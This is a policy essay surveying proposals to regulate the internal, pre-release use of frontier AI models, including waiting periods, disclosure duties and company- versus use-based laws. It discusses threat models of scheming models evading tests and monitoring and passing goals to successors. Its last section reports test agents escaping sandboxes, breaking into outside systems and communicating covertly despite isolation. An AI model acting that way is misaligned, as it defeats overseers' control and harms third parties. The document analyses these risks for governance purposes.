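In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* set out the basic argument that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Tests before release, such as crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and trials of medical devices, mainly protect the people who will use the product. This approach would suit AI only if the main danger came from malicious users or mass adoption.

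METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model to do harm. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons without anyone outside knowing. And an AI agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers, or persuading or coercing people into helping it. An agent might do this even during training.

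If customers or employees misuse a model, the company can take away their access. But once training has produced valuable weights, someone can steal them even if nobody ever runs the model again. METR therefore considers training much less reversible than either internal or external deployment. Tests run just before release come too late to prevent an earlier theft.

METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms from outside users, such as cybercrime through a developer's API or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It calls this testing probably necessary but not sufficient, and wants developers to continue it. METR had done such testing itself and had helped to build the approach it was criticising.

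METR recommended that developers forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it said, they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also said they should secure their existing weights before training more powerful models, monitor what staff and AI agents do, publish their policies for internal use, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. METR added that the public needs to know what unreleased models can do so that it can prepare. For example, people who know that a model can produce realistic pictures of any scene can be suitably suspicious of pictures.

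METR focused on incentives and access and gave no example of an unreleased model causing serious harm. Johnson recounts that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their testing environments and in some cases broke into real systems. These incidents made the possibility of agents acting on their own much less speculative.

### What employees get that customers don't

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, develops the argument in much more detail. It counts a system as internally deployed when only its developer can access or use it. Its proposals cover only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. They exclude most small, specialised systems, which are less likely to cause severe harm, although a small model that monitors other models could be an exception.

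Internal systems will probably differ from public ones in their safeguards, users, and uses. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Companies also have weaker incentives to make an internal system safe, since its faults don't drive away customers. An internal system might be able to read the company's algorithms, write code for its successor, and deploy that code. In the worst case, it could change its own weights or the software that monitors it.

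Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that employees may be able to rewrite a system's instructions, loosen its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other AI systems. Customers normally work through a fixed interface with limited permissions. With their wider access, employees could cause harm deliberately, or by accident with a badly written prompt.

Much of this was guesswork in April 2025, when Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had no public evidence of which affordances internal systems had. Later reporting suggests that they guessed well about at least one company, OpenAI, whose internal models could reach its source code, Slack messages and infrastructure.

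They also found a few signs of how long internal use can last. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A long internal period can reflect caution as much as secrecy. For example, OpenAI used the Voice Engine prototype for safety research.

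Companies may have growing reasons not to release their best models. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that could do their work might earn a company more if used internally than if sold. A company that expected the first developer of human-level AI to win most of the market also wouldn't want to give rivals a tool that could help them catch up. Stix and colleagues think some of the most advanced systems might never be released.

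### Loss of control and concealed power

Stix and colleagues focus on two threats. The first is that a company unknowingly uses a scheming system, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to automate AI research or even replace its safety researchers. The system's ordinary work would give it access to computing power and code. If it could also influence how the company trained the next model, it might pass its goals on to that model, and the company would then give the new model still more responsibility.

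For this to happen, the system would have to be scheming, the company's tests would have to miss it, and people would have to stop checking its work closely enough to notice. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is, but each condition becomes more plausible as models improve at recognising tests and write code faster than engineers can review it. A safety review before public release would come too late, because the damage would already have spread to the model's successors.

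The second threat is that a company could gain economic and political power without outsiders realising it. This could happen quickly if automated research led to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better ones. Stix and colleagues warn that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. The threat doesn't require a disobedient AI, and a perfectly loyal system might make it worse, since a few people could use such a system without the cooperation of a large staff.

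The two threats call for somewhat different safeguards. Better tests and monitoring could help a company notice a scheming model, but they would do little about executives secretly using an obedient one, because those executives would control the tests and monitoring. Someone outside the company would need to know how the model was being used.

### Lessons from industries that regulate work before sale

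Other industries already have rules for dangerous work done before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues reviewed rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research on nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft, new drugs and new medical devices. They paid most attention to biological agents, chemicals and pesticides, because these resemble AI most closely in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

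Three practices recurred. Companies and laboratories assess risks and take precautions under some form of oversight, give safety-critical information to selected people, and limit who inside the organisation can handle dangerous material and how.

Kwon and Casper point to similar practices at nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and in medicine, where companies submit plans before trials and results during them. In both cases, regulators can see the work while its risks are still poorly understood.

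These examples are good evidence that governments can supervise private work before sale without taking it over. They are weaker evidence of how much supervision would disrupt an AI company. A laboratory doesn't need the dangerous pathogen it studies for its other work, whereas an AI company may want thousands of employees to use its new model every day. Limiting access to the model could slow much of that work. Regulators can also draw up a list of dangerous pathogens, but with AI they would have to decide which models were dangerous enough to cover.

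### Five safeguards for internal use

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that one measure may catch what another misses.

| Recommendation | What the company would do | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and control scheming | Extend its safety policy to internal use, test for scheming beforehand, and add suitable safeguards | A capable model may hide its goals during the tests |
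| Set rules for internal use | Decide who may use the model and under what conditions, with access based on need and possibly security clearance | Managers may make exceptions for urgent work |
| Create oversight bodies | Set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise decisions and enforce the rules | The company itself sets up both bodies |
| Share information selectively | Give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a document on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards before internal use | Agencies need experts who can understand it and the power to respond |
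| Prepare for disasters | Agree on emergency procedures with government for threats that get past the other measures | Procedures may fail if nobody practises them |

Suppose a company wants to move a new coding agent from a sandbox to the cluster where the company trains its other models. Under these recommendations, the company would first test the agent for scheming and decide which teams could use it. The oversight bodies would review the decision, and a government agency would receive a description of the agent before the move. The company could then monitor the agent's work and cut off its access if something went wrong.

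The test for scheming is the least dependable part of the plan, since Apollo itself has said that no one yet knows how to test for it properly. The limits on access depend less on that test. If only 30 engineers can use the agent and it can't change the monitoring software, it can do less harm even if every test failed to detect its scheming.

Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, but they say this reflects the limits of their report, not a view about who should ultimately act. They suggest that governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for information about internal systems. The main reason to consider legal duties is that a company that expected to benefit from secrecy might refuse the offer.

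### What government could require or provide

Acharya and Delaney, in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), worry about theft and about models that are untrustworthy because someone sabotaged them or because training accidentally produced bad behaviour. In one experiment they cite, researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training data. If an attacker did this to a system that helps train other models, the fault could spread to all of them.

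They first propose that the US government require frontier companies to disclose more about their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. They would also have CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates models before release, extend its voluntary tests to earlier stages of development.

Acharya and Delaney also want the government to help with security. RAND, a research organisation, describes five levels of security for AI developers, from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. Acharya and Delaney argue that the fifth would be too expensive for any single company, and that a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind a less careful rival. The government could share intelligence about foreign attackers, stage mock attacks and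 help companies build stronger defences. It might also require security clearances for key staff.

Government involvement has risks of its own. In July 2025, a government staff member accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at the AI company xAI. An agency that receives secrets from every leading developer would be an attractive target, so it should collect only what it needs.

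Their last proposal is to use the time between internal and public availability as an "adaptation buffer". For example, security firms could use an unreleased model to fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic later did almost exactly this with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing.

### What a developer would have to disclose

A duty to disclose internal use needs to specify what developers must disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, proposes four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

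For a research agent, a company might report how well the agent performs on dangerous tasks, how many employees use it and for what, how the company limits and monitors it, and who approved its use. The usage information may be especially valuable, because tests don't measure how much a company relies on a system. An agent that writes 5% of the code for the next model raises different concerns from one that writes 95%, even if their test scores are identical.

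Disclosure can also do harm. A detailed account of a model's abilities shows thieves what is worth stealing, and a description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or the model, avoid it. METR accepts that secrecy gives some protection, and compares responsible disclosure with the practice of security researchers, who don't announce a software flaw the moment they find it. The conference paper considers the benefits and risks of disclosure for each category, and ways to reduce the risks. It suggests developers could use the framework for public documents and for the confidential reports that some new laws require. A company could therefore publish a general description of its monitoring and give the details only to a regulator.

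Disclosure is probably the least burdensome of these proposals, since it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. But if a regulator learns of a serious danger and has no power to intervene, it can do little more than ask the company to be careful.

### The cost of keeping a model inside

Many of today's safety measures delay public release without limiting internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in mid-2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively concludes that developers shouldn't delay release unless they also slow development and internal use.

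The argument starts with a company using an AI system to build a more capable one. If the first system is misaligned, it may pass its goals to its successor. By the time anyone reviews the successor for release, it may be able to pass the safety tests dishonestly, win the political argument over its release, or escape. Commercial and international competition would also push people to release it. The review would therefore do little about the danger, and by delaying release it would leave the public with an outdated idea of what AI can do.

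The author also objects to delay because it lets a small group keep the most powerful systems to itself for longer, and stops outsiders from using them for safety research or to improve public debate and cooperation. The first version of Mythos went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and the public still didn't have it four months later. The author thinks Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training, and that giving access to selected organisations, as Anthropic did, would miss most of the benefits of public release.

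The author discusses two serious objections. A released model can help criminals, and it can help competitors speed up their own AI research. The author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, is unsure about the medium term, and expects that delay would more likely do harm in the long term because society would be less prepared. The author calls help to competitors "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, though developers could try to block the use of public models for frontier AI research.

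Delaying the release of Mythos was useful against cyberattacks, which is a reason to give near-term misuse more weight. Glasswing gave its partners time to find serious software flaws while most potential attackers had no access to the model. An earlier release would have given the model to many more defenders, but attackers could also have started using it to look for those flaws before defenders could repair them.

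Delaying a model's release can protect the public from criminals, but it doesn't address the concern about misaligned research systems, because the developer's staff can still use the model, as Anthropic's could with Mythos. A regulator worried about both criminal misuse and internal use would need a separate rule for internal use.

### Restricting internal use without delaying release

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for their own research only after releasing it to the public. Using a METR chart, Brinton calculated that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026.

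The rule is simple and would reduce secrecy, but it would also give a company a new reason to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its own researchers couldn't use the model otherwise. The rule would be safer if vetted access or a release with strong filters also satisfied it.

A fixed waiting period avoids this problem. In annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. The proposal works as follows:

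1. The developer saves a checkpoint during training and sends an outside auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. This allows the auditor to confirm later which model the developer used, without receiving a copy.
2. For the length of the wait, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer may continue to train it.
3. When the wait ends, the developer may use that checkpoint more widely inside the company.
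4. In an emergency, the auditor can approve early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, such as damage from another model. A public body then confirms or cancels the approval.

The rule would cover a model family once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a minimum capability level would be exempt.

This approach answers much of the concern that regulating internal use would bring research to a halt. Suppose a developer files a new checkpoint every seven days and the wait is 10 days. Once the first wait is over, staff always have an approved checkpoint that is between 10 and 17 days old, so they work with a slightly older model instead of having none. With a 90-day wait, the newest approved checkpoint would be between 90 and 97 days old, a much greater handicap in such a fast-moving field.

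Some drawbacks would remain. Researchers often learn what a model can do by using it for real work, and a formal approval process could discourage them from trying unusual ideas. The strictest security measures, such as disconnecting a network from the internet, could also slow development and make recruiting harder. Safety researchers might lose access to the best tool for their work. annawang's proposal avoids some of these problems by exempting safety testing and further training. annawang rejects a version that would also stop the developer from training the next checkpoint, because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing.

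A more basic weakness is that a fixed wait doesn't guarantee a good test. A company could do very little testing for 10 days and then use the model anyway. Some problems also take longer to appear, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents. A regulator could also require the developer to meet a safety condition, but this would bring back the difficulty of deciding what evidence is good enough.

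The effect also depends on which uses the rule covers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that apply only inside the developer from uniform rules that also apply to external use. If a company could sell a new model immediately but had to wait before using it in its own research, its competitors might use the model for AI research first. The company could prohibit this in its terms of sale, but it would have to detect violations. A uniform delay removes that problem but brings back the drawbacks of late release.

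### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic tried several versions of these ideas on itself. Its chief executive had called for slower AI development in a September essay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the follow-up essay combined proposals for new laws with an account of what the company had already done.

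Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier.

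This commitment is narrower than annawang's proposal. During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety research, and the commitment doesn't prevent them from using it for other company business. It therefore does little about employees who misuse the model or an agent that tries to escape while doing ordinary work. Safety research may also be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. A tool that makes experiments more reliable, for example, could help with both.

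Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before training began. No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson reports that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

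A third step came closest to a review before internal use. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In the passage Johnson quotes, he didn't say how long the delay lasted.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, estimates how much these measures would slow AI progress. The estimates come from the group's own computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it. The table gives median results.

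| Measure | What can continue | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pre-training run by six weeks | AI research and development | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days with each new model | Capabilities research with older models | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| Wait 60 to 90 days with each new model | The same | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

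In the model, postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the postponement. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improvements when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay in dangerous capabilities.

A waiting period has a larger effect because the company must wait again with every new model. The group assumed that the rule would stay in force for as long as AI research was accelerating. For the 60-to-90-day version, it also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The results are the middle of a wide range, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain.

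Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay until superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They attribute these results to research continuing with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their figures broadly agree with Lifland's, which is mildly reassuring about the calculations but isn't independent evidence, since any error in the underlying model would affect both.

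These figures measure only how much the delay would slow the field. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is a strong reason to doubt that it will, but has very little bearing on whether Anthropic's next model will be harder to steal. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its main reasons for delaying the training run, and both could matter a good deal even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as before. Someone can steal a model's weights at any time after training, so it makes sense to improve security first.

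Critics thought Anthropic had done far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of rapid self-improvement. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be 84 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pre-training and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. The announcement doesn't give outsiders enough information to decide between them.

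Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer, and would also cap the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research. elifland and romeo consider such a cap about as good as delaying internal use, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay has more lasting effects. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers to block training and deployment when safeguards have not kept up, because this rewards companies for making their models safer.

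Amodei's legislative proposals would extend that approach to every frontier developer. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block internal training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, even though officials would often have to make disputed judgments based on imperfect tests, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

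## Regulating the company, or the use, instead of the model

Any rule on internal use has to specify which models it covers. Under annawang's waiting period, someone would have to keep judging whether a new checkpoint was capable enough to start another wait. A law could avoid these judgments by regulating the company that develops the models, or their use in fields such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure.

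### A trigger based on spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, July 2025) argues for regulating the company. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a carmaker could spend $2 billion on driving software without being covered.

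With a $1 billion annual spending threshold, the law would apply from January to a company that spent $600 million last year and plans to spend $1.2 billion this year, perhaps before it had trained a frontier model. The threshold is only an illustration, and lawmakers could count only spending on compute or combine several tests.

The paper puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these companies and their spending to change much more slowly than the models, so legislators could more easily keep the trigger up to date. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate their few technical staff on the largest developers.

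US law already regulates many banks and insurers partly by their size. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, since the developer can change its filters, tools or parameters at any time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a problem with making a law's coverage depend on dangerous capabilities. If a company's duties begin only when it discovers that a model can deceive people, it has a reason not to test for that ability. If coverage depends on spending instead, the company's legal status is the same whatever its tests find.

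### What the company would have to do

The paper describes a range of possible duties without endorsing any particular set. A lighter law would require a company to disclose how it trains and tests models, guards against disloyal staff and monitors important internal uses. A stricter one could require a risk management plan, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and outside auditors for especially risky decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with site licences, continuous inspections and security clearances.

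A company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying". Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems substantially more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the change a new model, an update, a change in scaffolding or a new training method. These duties would therefore cover a half-trained checkpoint or a model that only employees use, and the law wouldn't have to define when training ends.

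Someone would still have to decide which decisions are "major", much as companies decide which changes are material under the EU's voluntary code. If a company failed to disclose an important change, the change should still appear in its next regular report, which would limit the harm. But if reports came every three months, staff could use a much more capable model for most of that time before the regulator heard about it.

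The duties could also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's monitoring, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety committee.

### One product built from several models

Suppose a company spends $1.4 billion a year on general-purpose AI and sells an assistant to medical clinics. A large model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, plans the work. Four small models, trained with about 10^24 operations each, transcribe the consultation, search the patient's records, draft a letter and check the draft. The table compares three possible laws, assuming that the law for large developers includes reporting and security duties.

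| Event | Law for models trained with over 10^26 operations | Law for large developers | Law for medical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the planner with 40 copies of a small model | No longer applies to any model in the product | Still applies, and the company reports the change if it is major | Still applies |
| It fine-tunes the transcription model every week | Does not apply | Regular reports include any major new capability | The clinic may have to check that transcripts are still accurate |
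| Its engineers use the planner to help build a successor | Applies only if the law extends to internal use | Applies | Does not apply |
| A thief copies a secret training method | Does not apply, since a method is not a model | Applies | Does not apply |
| A start-up that spends $50 million a year sells a rival assistant | Depends on the start-up's training compute | Does not apply | Applies |

The first row is similar to a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. They see no reason to assume that dozens or hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

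Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In another of their examples, a company has a very capable agent that lacks certain non-public data about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some of it. The agent might be able to use the weaker model's data, so testing each model alone could miss the danger. A regulator that supervised the whole company could ask which models can work together.

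*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that a developer may have several models that differ only by a little fine-tuning. Separate duties for each model could be redundant, so policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models.

### Rules for high-risk uses

Regulating use is attractive mainly because a wrong drug dose from an AI assistant harms a patient just as much whether a large company or a start-up built the assistant. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody uses it harmfully, any more than the developer of a web browser can. He wanted regulation to concentrate on areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

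The venture capital firm a16z makes a similar argument by comparing AI models to hammers. It says the law punishes people who injure others with hammers but has no separate regime for how to make them. The firm argues that rules on model development would burden "Little Tech", its name for smaller technology companies, without directly protecting consumers. It invests in such companies, so it has an interest in the outcome.

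A use-based law could set different duties for the same model, depending on the harm a mistake might do. For example, a clinic could use an AI assistant to write a party invitation without following any special rules. If it used the assistant to rank job applicants, it might have to test for bias and let applicants challenge the results. If the assistant recommended drug doses, the clinic might need approval, a doctor's review of each recommendation and a way to report errors.

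The organisation using a model often knows things that its developer doesn't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a developer probably can't predict how the risks differ between a bank using its model in Frankfurt and one using it in London. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody could certify an agent in advance for every tool and setting, because some of the tools don't exist yet. The article recommends continuous evaluation in the real world, modelled on how governments regulate consequential activities such as driving and practising medicine.

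Rules on use can also cover products with many parts. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) built DBOT, a system that values companies, and describe it in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. One agent calculates a share price, while others compare the company with its rivals, test the assumptions and write the report. A rule on investment advice could apply to the finished valuation, however many agents contributed to it.

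Supporters disagree about who should enforce such rules. Nvidia and IBM have suggested leaving enforcement to existing regulators, so that aviation authorities would deal with AI in aircraft and medical authorities with AI in hospitals. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare this to the shortcuts programmers take under deadline, which make later changes harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

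Regulating use might also avoid a free speech dispute in the United States, because requiring a licence to publish model weights could restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval procedures would give developers sufficient legal safeguards even if the First Amendment protects language models. The free speech objection is therefore a reason to draft a licence carefully, and it is weaker against a duty to protect weights from theft.

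### Who bears the cost of use rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the idea that use rules leave developers free to innovate. They argue that if compliance is expensive, fewer businesses will adopt AI, and developers will lose customers. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and most corporate users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services.

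The bill defined a decision so broadly that the term could include small steps towards the final one. An employer might have had to assess a social media algorithm that influenced who saw a job advertisement, or a language model that helped to write the job description. If 500 companies each used one model for 20 such tasks, they would have to assess 10,000 uses, and many of the companies would have to ask the developer technical questions that even experts might struggle to answer.

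This is good evidence that a use-based law can be far broader than its supporters intend. It is weaker evidence against regulating use in general, because a legislature could limit the duties to final decisions about loans, treatment or employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable when an insurer or a bank uses AI for such decisions. They also base their case only on the text of a bill, so they can't show what compliance would have cost.

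Ball has previously rejected a similar argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had warned that regulating use means checking "everyone's 'use' of everything" and would end in universal surveillance, while developers could handle rules on the technology by themselves. Ball called this "a serious misunderstanding" in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Carnegie paper doesn't go as far as Mowshowitz did, but it raises the same concern that rules on use affect many more people than rules on developers.

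### Harms with no regulated user

A rule for clinics cannot prevent harm that a model causes before any clinic has it. ROME, the coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, had no customers for a medical or financial regulator to supervise. Dhar and Sedoc argue for guardrails on use because Anthropic reported that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites, but a duty on Anthropic would address that more directly than a duty on banks or hospitals.

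Even after a model is released, its users may be unable to detect a dangerous tendency it acquired in training. They may also be the victims, for example if the model blackmails or defrauds them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it makes little sense to address such risks by regulating users. The Center for AI Policy similarly argues that rules on use fail to address rogue systems, rapid progress, and misuse that spans many fields.

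Legislators also have to know which uses to regulate. Jeremie Harris told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and compared regulating them one by one to "whac-a-mole". He limited this criticism to the more extreme risks. The EU met some of this problem when it wrote its AI Act. According to Leicht's *A Moving Target*, the drafters first concentrated on deployed systems, then had to add rules for general-purpose models at the last minute.

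Supporters of use rules could reply that a developer is a user too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule on financial trading could apply to a developer that used its own model to trade. A legislature could also list automated AI research as a high-risk use. The law would then cover some internal deployment, but not stolen weights or an agent that misbehaves in training. If legislators added those too, it would look much like a law for frontier developers.

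### Small firms, restructuring and open weights

A law that covers only large developers would miss a small one that builds a risky model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which appeared before the Carnegie paper, cautions against generic thresholds based on the developer and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. It also warns that such thresholds could include huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The report mainly criticizes customary measures such as the number of employees. A threshold that counts only spending on general-purpose AI largely avoids including those huge companies, but it could still miss a small firm with efficient methods.

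If the cost of matching a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a $900 million model for $100 million after two years. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer compute thresholds combined with other measures. They argue that the special challenges of these models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably) or their users".

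In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball defends company size as a trigger by arguing that businesses generally want to grow, whereas compute is a cost they want to cut. This argument works well for a trigger based on revenue or customers, but less well for the Carnegie paper's own trigger, research spending, which is also a cost. Even a16z, which would rather regulate use, prefers revenue thresholds to those based on compute or training costs.

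A large company might also try to avoid regulation by dividing itself up. If the company in the clinic example split its $1.4 billion in spending equally among three subsidiaries, each would spend about $467 million, well under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. A draft statute by Ball uses a threshold of 25 million monthly users and combines the users of affiliates under common control. California's revenue test also counts affiliates together, according to the California Department of Technology. These rules would be less useful against independent firms that divide the work by contract, because those firms have no common owner.

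Open-weight models are harder to regulate through the company. A law could cover the large company that publishes a model, but it might not cover someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards, since that person may spend only a few thousand dollars. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

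Rules for developers and rules for uses can cover some of each other's gaps. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, recommends frontier regulation that complements rules for particular uses. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) considers the risks in industries that apply AI to be as important as the risks of frontier models. In the clinic example, medical rules would apply to the start-up's assistant, and developer rules would require the large company to protect its weights.

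Such a combination would still do little to stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home. Ordinary criminal law applies, but often only after the harm is done. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models that spread beyond the largest developers. They write that strict limits on possessing or using such models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence.

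## How much danger has appeared before release?

METR argued in January 2025 that an unreleased model could endanger the public, but it gave no example of one that had. By the end of September 2026, there were several examples. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

The best evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI published a technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers most of the company's cases, and Anthropic has since published a fuller assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, describes one of its own tests in its *Incident Report*. Google's case is less well documented because the company confirmed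 it only after a newspaper reported it.

| Test | Models and stage | Affordances | Safeguards | Reported harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A research model never meant for release, and a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol | A sandbox with no direct internet access, which agents escaped | Isolation, but no product filters or automatic review | Access to Hugging Face's live systems, credentials and four private code repositories | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
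| Anthropic, from January | An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, plus Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, in tests of the kind run before release | Internet access left open by mistake | Safety training, but no product filters | Break-ins at several organisations, and access to several hundred rows of one company's data | Anthropic, in July and August |
| Google, May | Gemini, in testing before deployment | Internet access left open by mistake | A test environment meant to be offline | Break-ins at three companies, with no information reportedly taken | The testing contractor told Google in late July |
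| AISI, July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in versions not on sale | Internet access allowed on purpose | Sandbox, but cyber filters switched off | No real-world harm found | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure its models' maximum hacking ability. OpenAI says that a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. It had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

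ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a software service they shared.

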